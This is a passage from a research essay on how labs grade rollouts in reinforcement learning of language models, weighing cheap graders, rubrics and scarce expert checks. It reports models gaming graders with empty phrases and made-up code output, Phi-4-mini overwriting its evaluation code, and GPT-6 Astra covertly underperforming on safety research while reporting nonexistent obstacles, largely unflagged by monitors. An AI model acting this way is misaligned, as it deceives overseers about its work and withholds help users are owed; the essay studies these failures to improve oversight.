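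A good attempt can also become a training example. Barber and Denain describe "gold trajectories", attempts that a person has verified, which labs use in supervised training. The model learns to imitate the attempt, so one good example is enough, and it doesn't have to come from the model's current version. Kourabi and Patel report that labs keep records from earlier runs and use them in later stages of training. Expert verdicts would help a lab avoid teaching the next model to imitate attempts that only appeared to succeed.

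Late verdicts can also help a lab choose which version of the model to keep. *AgenticRoboRL* reports nine rounds of training, but its results are for the version saved after the sixth, which was selected using separate validation situations. A lab could use expert verdicts in the same way. If it learned on day 20 that its model had been faking test results since day 12, it could go back to the version from day 11, fix the grader and continue from there, losing nine days of computing.

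## What judges the samples that no expert checks?

Programs and other models judge almost all of them. In the base case, experts can check just under 1% of the 4.8 million rollouts, so more than 99% of the rewards depend on cheaper graders. These graders can agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. But a grader's average accuracy doesn't reliably predict how training will turn out, because a model may learn to trigger the same grading mistake in nearly every answer.

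In published runs, programs grade most of the tasks. Models graded about 15% of the tasks for MiniMax-M1, 20% for Olmo 3 Think and 45% for DeepSeek-R1. Mehta and Chen also used rubrics and a grading model to train Nemotron 3.5 Super on written requests. If models graded 15% to 45% of the rollouts in the base case, as they did with tasks in the three larger runs, they would judge between 0.7 million and 2.2 million rollouts.

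| Grader | What people have examined | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Program that matches answers | The problem and its reference answer | Rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form |
| Program that runs tests | The task and sometimes the tests | Accepts code that fails in untested cases |
| Model with a rubric | The task and its rubric | Gives credit for seeming to meet a criterion |
| Reward model | A sample of earlier outputs | Prefers a style that raters liked |
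| Model with written principles | The principles | Applies the same bias to every answer |

### Matching answers and running tests

A program needs very little computation to compare a final answer with a reference. In mathematics, it rarely accepts a wrong answer but often rejects a right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatic graders and found that at least 99% of the mathematics answers such programs accepted were correct. On average, though, the programs accepted only 86–93% of the correct answers, and on general science questions only 35–58%.

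Small differences in setup can greatly change which answers a checker accepts. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. The audit also found a checker that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. The reference may also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, although people made those labels step by step.

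Tests for computer programs more often accept bad work, because they cover only the cases their author thought of. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80-fold, models' pass rates fell by up to 19–29%. OpenAI criticised the tests in SWE-bench Verified mainly for being too strict, yet an automated attacker found an incorrect fix that passed on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Having a language model write the tests doesn't solve the problem, since in one audit 61.9% of such tests rejected even the reference solution.

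Running tests takes more computing than matching answers, since each attempt needs a working copy of the software, but it still takes no expert time. A lab can also add a small model that rechecks only the answers the program rejects. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this made each training step 6% longer and raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

### Scoring against a rubric

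A model with an expert-written rubric can grade work that has no single right answer. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, which draws on the work of 262 physicians. Its criteria add points for useful content and subtract points for errors. The grader adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets and divides by the highest possible total (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026, *JHealthBench-L*).

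Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms, and −8 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that recommends both the ambulance and the dose scores (10 − 8) / 15, or 13%. If the grader overlooks the dose, the score rises to 67%.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, achieved a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. This measure gives equal weight to the criteria physicians considered met and those they considered unmet, and 1 means perfect agreement. It is stricter than counting matching verdicts. Physicians considered 77% of the criteria met, so a grader that always answered "met" would match them that often, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

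Physicians also disagree with each other. Their agreement with one another ranged from 55% to 75%, as did their agreement with the grading model. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer judged against one criterion. They mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. Missing context in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Task writers could therefore prevent some disagreements by supplying the missing details, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

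Equal agreement doesn't make the model a safe replacement for physicians, because one grading model may make the same mistake in every rollout of a run. Many physicians working on different cases will make fairly scattered mistakes. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts.

How often graders agree also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians each made 82,500 matching decisions about answers to Chinese medical questions. For the three models on which they agreed most, 5–7% of cases fell below a low-agreement threshold, compared with more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A lab that validates its grader on last year's model therefore can't assume the grader will be equally reliable on the new one.

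Even a perfect grader gives wrong rewards if the rubric is wrong. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, for example by replacing foreign emergency numbers and treatment guidelines. They graded answers with both the adapted rubrics and a plain machine translation. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated the same grading. The ranking of the 18 models they tested stayed broadly the same, so an average score would have hidden most of these errors. But training uses the reward for each individual answer, so the errors would still affect it.

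A language model can write much of such a rubric if experts check it. GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese version, and specialists accepted its proposals for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Most of the remaining criteria kept the plain translation. Two other physicians then reviewed the criteria without knowing who had written each one, and approved 93.6% without changes. Labs could use this method to cover more tasks with the same amount of expert time, although people who start from a draft may overlook what it leaves out.

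### What a rubric judgment costs

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost and accuracy of a rubric grader on much longer work. In this benchmark, AI agents must reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers by writing all the code themselves. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from an author of the paper. The rubrics divide the work into 8,316 requirements, each small enough for an expert who knows the paper to check in under 15 minutes. Grading one attempt by hand still takes tens of hours.

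To test automatic graders, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the verdicts.

| Grading model | F1 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the grader. If an expert takes 20 hours to grade an attempt, at the $167 an hour that a lab pays including the vendor's share, grading by hand costs about $3,300, or 50 times as much as using o3-mini. But o3-mini's accuracy was 83%, and a rubric has 416 requirements on average, so about 70 verdicts per attempt would be wrong. The five hand-graded attempts also came from people, not from a model trained to get high scores from the grader. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that o3-mini is less accurate than an expert, and they recommend testing it with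 submissions designed to fool it.

Each PaperBench requirement cost about 16 cents to grade. At that price, applying a ten-point rubric would cost $1.60 per rollout, and grading all 4.8 million rollouts in the base case would cost about $7.7 million, compared with $3.2 billion for expert checks. Short answers would cost much less to grade, because the PaperBench grader read around 120,000 tokens for every requirement. Writing the rubrics may well cost a lab more than applying them.

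### Predicting human ratings

A reward model is trained on outputs that people have rated, instead of being given a rubric. It typically gives an answer a single score in one pass, so it takes less compute than a model that reasons about ten criteria in turn. GDPval's automated grader, trained this way, agreed with experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other.

That comparison used outputs similar to those that people had rated. As training continues, the model's outputs change and the predictions become less reliable. Eventually the predicted rating may keep rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in 2022 and derived scaling laws for it, according to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026).

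Developers later moved much of their training to mathematics and code, where programs could replace the reward model, and many assumed these rewards would be hard to exploit. Other researchers tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step instead of the whole answer. These models can reward the appearance of good reasoning. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers. In another, training a small model against such a grader lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 71% to 31%.

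The grader that is most accurate on a fixed test doesn't always produce the best model when used for training. Gupta and Joshi report that a model working through a checklist scored below specialised reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of graders, but training with it produced better models.

### Written principles and self-judgment

A developer can also write general principles, such as that an answer should be honest and shouldn't help anyone commit a crime, and have a model choose which of two answers follows them better. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. People write the principles once and don't have to look at individual tasks or answers, so each comparison only requires a model to read two answers.

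No figure comparable to HealthBench's shows how often such judgments match those of experts. On general questions, Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which model judges agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, as often as the evaluators agreed with each other. That result doesn't show that a principle such as "be accurate" would help a judge notice that the German tenancy memo relied on repealed law. The judge would have to know the current law or look it up.

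Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because language models tend to make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis in which the votes of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes. A stronger judge may miss these mistakes too. In one experiment, a model trained on the verdicts of reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the more capable judge used to test it, and won 89.6% of its comparisons in creative writing.

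Some methods need no reference answer from people. The model attempts a problem many times, and its most common answer becomes the reference. At the start of one experiment, that answer was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. This can happen because wrong answers often differ from each other. If four of 16 attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other 12 give various other wrong answers, the method correctly gives those 12 a reward of zero.

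On a small set of competition problems, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9 to 40.2. It becomes unreliable in longer training on larger sets. In a study of several such methods, even the most stable one collapsed by around 1,000 steps. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

### Random errors

The effect of a grader's mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose it accepts bad answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects good ones with probability ρ⁻, and nothing else about an answer affects the chance of an error. Let r* be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The average reward is then:

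E[reward | r*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*

If the grader accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 30% of good ones, bad answers receive an average reward of 0.2 and good ones 0.7. GRPO compares each answer with others in its group, so the shared 0.2 cancels out. The model learns from the remaining difference of 0.5, which researchers call J. In theory, grading errors slow learning without changing its direction if J is positive, stop it if J is zero, and make the model worse if J is negative.

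Some experiments come close to this prediction. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the mathematics test MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. When half the rewards were reversed, the model learned nothing.

Other models and settings are more sensitive to reward errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. In a study of programming tasks, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Another study, which used a fixed amount of training and stronger limits on how far the model could change, found drops of 0.2 to 30.7 points. Accepting bad answers seems to do more harm than rejecting good ones. At a J of 0.3, one model scored 14.6 when most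 errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

### Learning from rewards that carry no information

Random rewards have even improved some models, which the formula can't explain. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had nothing to do with its answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, not far below the 29.1 points it gained from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition test.

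Researchers still disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the model. They argued that clipping strengthens the model's existing habits, in Qwen's case working through problems in code. Others suspect that the model had seen the test during its earlier training. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers, which is consistent with this suspicion.

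*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It finds clipping too weak to produce the gains, reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, and attributes them to the strength of the starting model. It also argues that its training problems were new to Qwen2.5-Math because they don't appear in the model's listed sources. This argument assumes the list is complete, and it doesn't establish whether the model had seen the test problems.

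*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) takes a similar view of the starting model's role. In experiments with OLMo 2, two starting models given the same rollouts and random rewards changed by different amounts. On this account, training can make an existing ability easier to use even when the rewards don't indicate which answers are correct. None of these explanations suggests that random rewards could teach a model new knowledge, such as German tenancy law.

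The dispute also limits how much a lab can rely on the reassuring results about noise. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### When a model learns to trigger the mistake

Egashira and colleagues compared random grading errors with errors that follow a pattern. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums with decimals, which a program can always check correctly, and deliberately added errors to the grader. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular mathematical format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to use a different format.

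When the grader accepted wrong answers that contained a certain word, the effect depended heavily on the word. With "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. With "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The models put "Certainly" at the start of otherwise normal reasoning, but for "python" they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output.

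Under GRPO, a rare word can spread if the grader wrongly rewards it. Suppose a model makes four wrong attempts at a sum, and one contains the word "python". The grader mistakenly gives that attempt a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the advantage is about +1.7 for that attempt and about −0.6 for each of the others. The next update makes code-like answers more likely, which gives the grader more chances to repeat the mistake. This can happen even when the grader's measured error rate is close to zero at the start of training.

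Real graders have similar weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested model judges on answers with no content, such as a single colon or the phrase "Thought Process:". Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted 80.6% of them on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. When researchers trained a model with a vulnerable judge, 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". An expert would notice this after reading a few rollouts, but the average reward alone would look excellent.

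The same work trained new judges on incomplete answers labelled as wrong. This nearly eliminated the problem in tests, and the paper concluded that the new judges are safe to use in reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody had tested their defences during training. In a separate experiment, a repaired judge prevented the collapses that had occurred before, but a new search found other meaningless text that fooled such judges 9–31% of the time.

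Rubric graders can fail in ways that are harder to notice. Gupta and Joshi describe a weak medical judge that wrongly accepted 10.3% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8% of met ones. Its J (one minus the two error rates) was therefore about 0.83, which would be harmless if its errors were random. But as training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge avoided that trend, but other judges comparing the answers without a rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric left out things that made answers good.

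A mistake that follows a pattern does such damage only if the model learns to exploit it. In one study, lenient programming tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and the false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. In another, researchers gave a judge eight artificial biases, and the model exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. At Olmo 3's pace, that would take 19 hours to five and a half days, so experts who read rollouts daily might catch the slower cases before they spread.

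Agents can also cheat by changing the grader, if they have access to it. In one programming experiment, the small model Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite the code that evaluated it, and did so in 99.9% of its attempts. Only 1.2% of its solutions were correct. Models can also learn to cheat from examples. After supervised training on worked attempts, only 1.2% of which contained cheating, two of six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

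### A problem that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed

OpenAI described a less obvious failure in November 2026. Its researchers had noticed that when they asked GPT-6 Astra to help with safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles. They built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden rubric when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like work on improving AI capabilities. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

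The gap grew from nearly zero to six percentage points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that, in one test, a grader used in that training rated secretly withholding help above openly refusing or doing the whole task. This is consistent with a low-cost reward encouraging bad work, but OpenAI could not establish that the grader caused the gap. Subtracting the effect of one supervised training dataset from the finished model made the gap disappear, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

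OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, says the monitors didn't flag the underperformance in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed it. The model's written reasoning usually contained no clear decision to do less. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every attempt whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation.

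A monitor or an expert reading one of these attempts would have struggled to tell reluctance from ordinary failure, since Astra left 84% of the items unfinished even on the capabilities tasks. The difference became clear when OpenAI compared many attempts at matched tasks. The hidden rubric was also an easy signal to collect, and it worked because OpenAI had designed the comparison around a problem people had already noticed.

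## Which samples should the scarce checks go to?

Expert checks do more good when a lab uses them to measure and correct an automated grader than when it uses them to reward individual rollouts. Many of the checks should go to cases where the grader is probably wrong. But the lab also needs to check a random sample, because checking only suspicious cases can't show how often the others are flawed. Even if 15,000 random checks found no flaws, a run of 5 million rollouts could still contain about 1,000 flawed ones.

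### Random checks as the reward

The simplest plan is to use experts' verdicts as the reward and ignore every unchecked rollout. In the base case, that leaves 45,000 verdicts to train the model, enough for 88 updates at DeepSeek's 512 rollouts per update. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 updates. The experts would also have to check whole groups of attempts, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task. If a lab spread the 45,000 checks randomly over 4.8 million rollouts, only about 1% of groups of 16 would contain two or more checked attempts.

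Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 Atari study, proposed counterfactual human oversight, a way for rare reviews to influence every decision. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists it as a project with a recommended grant of $50,000 from the Future of Life Institute.

In the procedure that Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* explains, the system flips a biased coin before each decision, with a small probability of heads, such as 0.001%. Whatever the result, the system predicts what a person would say if asked, and acts on that prediction. A person receives the relevant context and gives a verdict only if the coin lands heads. The verdict can come long after the decision, so the person can spend hours on a decision that the system made in seconds. At a probability of 0.001%, a run of 4.8 million rollouts would need only 48 reviews, or about 190 expert hours at four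 hours each.

The coin flip makes the reviewed cases representative. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* compares this with the usual practice of training a system on a labelled dataset and then deploying it. The deployed system may meet different cases or rely on a coincidence in the training data. Under counterfactual oversight, people decide whether to label a case only after the system has acted on it. If the system can't predict that decision, the labelled cases can't differ noticeably from the others, so a system that behaves well on average when people check should also do so when they don't.

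This guarantee fails if the system can tell which cases people will review. For example, if experts only ever read short rollouts, a model could learn to cheat only in long ones. The system also has to predict people's verdicts well. Christiano expected this to be possible by the time AI reached roughly human level, because predicting a person's judgment never requires superhuman ability. He thought weaker systems might need regular reviews. The verdicts must also be right, and the system must have no incentive to cut people out of the process. Christiano acknowledged that his proposal does little to remove that incentive.

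Standard reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the algorithm learns from the rewards a model received, not from what a reviewer would have said. If experts check 3% of rollouts at random, a model will cheat about 32 times, on average, before an expert checks a rollout in which it cheated. At the base-case share of just under 1%, the average rises to about 106. Each undetected success makes cheating more likely, so the rare penalty has to be large enough to cancel the effect of all of them.

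### Random checks as a correction

A lab can calculate a penalty of the right size by giving every rollout a cheap score and correcting the ones that experts check. Let c be the cheap grader's score, d the score after a deep check, and p the probability that experts check the rollout. The corrected reward is:

- c, if nobody checks the rollout
- c + (d − c) / p, if experts check it

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many random draws equals the expert's score:

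(1 − p) × c + p × [c + (d − c) / p] = c + (d − c) = d

Suppose a model cheats in 100 rollouts. The cheap grader gives each one a reward of 1, but the correct reward is 0. Experts check three of them, and each of those gets a reward of 1 − 1/0.03, or about −32.3. The other 97 rollouts keep their reward of 1. The total is 97 − 97 = 0, so the average reward for cheating is 0.

However, individual rewards become extremely noisy. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), and the correction multiplies that event by (d − c)/p. The added variance is therefore:

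(d − c)² × (1 − p) / p

With pass-or-fail scores, (d − c)² is 1 when the graders disagree and 0 when they agree. The table gives the average added variance for the base case and for a 3% check rate, which a lab could reach by using a tenth of its yearly expert hours on one run.

| Cheap grader | Experts check 3% | Experts check 0.94% (base case) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with experts on 10% of rollouts | 3.2 | 11 |
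| None (c is always 0), and half the outputs are good | 16 | 53 |

The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is at most 0.25. Even with a fairly good cheap grader and a 3% check rate, the correction adds about 13 times that maximum.

Suppose a model trained with GRPO makes 16 attempts at a task and the cheap grader passes nine. Experts check one of the nine and reject it, so its reward becomes −32.3. The group's mean falls to −1.5 and its standard deviation rises to about 8. The rejected attempt gets an advantage of −3.9, the eight other passes get +0.3, and the seven failures get +0.2. Training now makes the failures more likely, whereas without the check they would have had an advantage of −1.1 and become less likely.

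The corrected advantages are biased too, because the standard deviation also depends on which rollouts the experts check. A lab could cap the correction to reduce the noise, but then the penalties would no longer cancel the rewards for undetected cheating.

The noise matters much less when a lab averages over many rollouts. With a 3% check rate and 10% disagreement, the corrected scores of 4.8 million rollouts would give the average true reward to within about 0.17 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A lab needs far fewer checks to measure a grader. If the true disagreement rate is 10%, the lab can estimate it to within about two points from 1,000 random checks. It could also divide its 45,000 checks among 100 kinds of task and measure the grader on each to within about three points, to find which rubrics or tests need repair.

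Statisticians use the same correction to draw conclusions from machine predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) combines a small labelled dataset with a much larger one that has only machine predictions. In all its demonstrations, confidence intervals that treated the predictions as true labels did not contain the correct value. A lab makes the same mistake when it reports its grader's average score as the trained model's true success rate.

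The check rate can vary between rollouts. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) give each case its own probability of being checked and divide the correction by that probability. The estimate remains unbiased, and it becomes more precise if people check more often where they expect larger errors. In experiments with opinion surveys, census data and proteins, their method could reduce the number of labels needed by more than 80% compared with a conventional estimate.

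Suppose an automatic warning flags 10% of rollouts, and these contain half of the grader's errors. Checking 7.5% of the flagged rollouts and 2.5% of the others takes as many checks as checking 3% of all rollouts, but lowers the added variance from 3.2 to 2.6. If the flagged rollouts contained 90% of the errors, the best rates would be 15% for flagged rollouts and 1.7% for the others, and the added variance would fall to 1.1. Even that is too much noise for rewarding single rollouts.

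Experts' verdicts can also be used to retrain the automated grader, so that each verdict affects the scores of many similar rollouts. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a language model's internal activations to spread the judgments in a small labelled set to unlabelled comparisons. In a small human evaluation, models trained on the resulting labels did better than models trained on 100 times as many original labels with one training method, but worse with another that was more sensitive to labelling errors. Labels of this kind record quick preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that a few deep checks on legal memos would spread as well.

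A retrained grader also becomes outdated as the model changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) avoids collecting new human comparisons by giving more weight to old ones that resemble what the current model writes, and recalculating the weights as the model changes. But reweighting can't show how people would judge a trick that never appeared in the old data, so the lab still needs some fresh checks.

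### Sending experts the difficult cases

If a cheap grader scores about 90% of rollouts correctly, about nine in ten random checks will only confirm its score. A lab that could identify the rollouts the grader got wrong would find many more errors with the same number of checks.

Miranda and colleagues (2025) developed HyPER, a method for deciding which preference comparisons should go to people and which to a model. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), HyPER predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then picks the most promising mixture. The experiments tested reward models and their use in choosing the best of several answers, but left open whether the benefits carry over to reinforcement learning.

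In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for labels that don't fit the general pattern. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair, and a reward model learns from these choices. The method then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Strong agreement suggests that the label is right, and strong disagreement suggests that it is wrong. Where the disagreement is most extreme, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People judge other pairs near the bottom of the ranking, where the disagreement is less extreme.

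The next reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more influence, and on the AI labels that seem most reliable. It produces a new ranking, from which people label another batch. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with 6% of the human labels that full annotation would need. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Accuracy barely improved when the researchers removed the human labels, or when they kept them but neither repeated them nor filtered out doubtful AI labels.

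Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models on the different sets of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each model's answers with those it gave before preference training.

| Labels used | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
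| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF may have beaten the fully human labels because it filtered out noisy ones, but its accuracy on HH-RLHF is surprisingly high. According to *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), the dataset's creators found that people agreed on only 63% of comparisons in their helpfulness data. The labels in the RLTHF test may therefore have been more consistent than human judgments usually are, which would make mistakes easier to find.

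Even if the same saving applied to deep checks, the lab still couldn't cover every rollout in the base case. Six percent of 4.8 million rollouts is 288,000, more than six times the 45,000 that the lab can check. For tasks, 6% of 150,000 is 9,000, which the lab could easily check.

Even with perfect targeting, experts would have too much work if the cheap grader made many errors. In the budget experiments in *ACT as Human* (2025), GPT-4o labelled data, then flagged its own likely mistakes for people to review. The ideal number of reviews equals the number of mistakes, but GPT-4o missed some of them. Adding a 10% buffer to the review budget nearly eliminated the resulting loss in four of six datasets and reduced it in the other two. If a grader were wrong about 10% of the rollouts in the base case, experts would need to review 480,000 rollouts even with perfect flagging.

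A model's stated confidence is not enough to choose which samples experts should check. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) distinguishes an LLM judge's ignorance from disagreement among experts. A judge may be unsure about a legal memo because it doesn't know the current statute, or because lawyers themselves disagree about how much detail a memo needs. An expert check is more useful in the first case, where a verdict resolves the doubt, than in the second, where more verdicts would only confirm that lawyers disagree.

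Lail tested a language model's confidence by having it predict rolls of 500 three-sided dice with hidden biases. When the description contained no information about the bias, the model's average stated confidence was 91 out of 100. When the description revealed the bias almost exactly, its predictions were nearly perfect but its confidence averaged 15. Sending experts the cases where the model's stated confidence was lowest would have worked no better than choosing at random.

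In a second test, Lail used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. Selecting the 10% of pairs where the judge seemed to lack the most information removed 83% more error than selecting those with the highest total uncertainty. A much simpler rule, which sent people the pairs with the fewest existing labels, did about as well. The judge was about equally familiar with all the pairs, so the experiment could not show whether the more complicated method helps when familiarity varies.

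Some systems send uncertain cases to a stronger model instead of a person. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to estimate how unfamiliar a comparison was and passed unfamiliar ones to DeepSeek-R1. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where differences in style can mislead a grader, DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time and a leading reward model 46.6%, which is worse than guessing. Sending uncertain pairs to the stronger judge improved grading and later training more than sending the same number of random pairs.

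Judging rollouts with a language model can be cheap enough to do before any expert gets involved. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-6 at low reasoning effort costs about $12 per 1,000 judgments, so judging all 4.8 million rollouts would cost about $58,000 if they were as short as the paper's samples. The paper's system accepts an inexpensive judge's confident decisions and sends the rest to a stronger model. However, on prose without a reference answer, every language model tested performed close to chance but was still confident. A judge that doesn't know about the 2025 amendment could easily be confident in a wrong verdict on the German tenancy memo.

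### Fewer and better labels

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that experts supervising advanced AI will more often lack the time to understand an action than the ability to understand it. If a model changes a large code base, a reviewer may need hours to understand the surrounding code before spotting a security flaw. Shlegeris thinks people often misunderstand the main difficulty because they imagine actions that nobody could understand.

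In the base case, experts have 180,000 hours to check 4.8 million rollouts, or about two and a quarter minutes each. Shlegeris suggests that larger models may learn more from each example, in which case it could be best to collect far fewer labels and spend much more on each. If a model could learn as much from 48,000 rollouts, the same experts would have three hours and 45 minutes for each, nearly enough to check every one in depth.

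Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this choice on tasks converted into yes-or-no decisions, such as answering multiple-choice science questions. They trained Llama-3 8B first on labels from a smaller model and then on correct labels. They priced correct labels at a hypothetical $1 each and the smaller model's labels at $0.10, then looked for the best mixture at each budget.

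Averaged over five tasks, cheap labels alone worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture of the two worked best between $256 and $512, and correct labels alone worked best from $1,024 up.

| Budget | Accuracy with the best mixture | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

A small budget buys too few correct labels to teach the model the task, so many imperfect ones are more useful. Once the model has learned most of what it can from cheap labels, correct ones become worth their higher price. Cheap labels take up a little under half of the money in the $257 mixture, but only about 4% in the $1,025 mixture.

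Mallen and Belrose also tried selecting the examples the model was least certain about to get correct labels. This selection raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a $257 budget, but made no difference at the two larger budgets. Adding two example questions to each prompt raised accuracy by up to five percentage points, even though those questions had cheap labels.

Larger models needed fewer correct labels, which supports Shlegeris's suggestion. On a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 to 1,024 correct labels brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew, but did not reliably do so for the 8B model. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with as few as 10 examples. In these experiments, models were trained without reinforcement learning to express knowledge they mostly already had. Mallen and Belrose also couldn't test accuracy above 99%, where it is unclear whether good labels matter more or less.

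Their thresholds therefore give only a rough idea of what a lab should buy. The base case has 45,000 deep checks, far more than the thousand or so correct labels at which prioritizing quality worked best in these experiments. But the lab has to spread those checks over many fields. With 100 fields, each would get 450 checks, which is in the range where a mixture worked best.

Human labels aren't always better than a model's. Banerjee and colleagues compared human preference labels, priced at $1.30 each, with artificial conversations and labels that cost one or two cents. They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on each kind of data. Spending $200–400 on artificial data gave most of its benefit. Matching it on helpfulness took about $13,000 of human data, and worked for only two of the three models. On summaries, human data didn't match it at any budget they tested.

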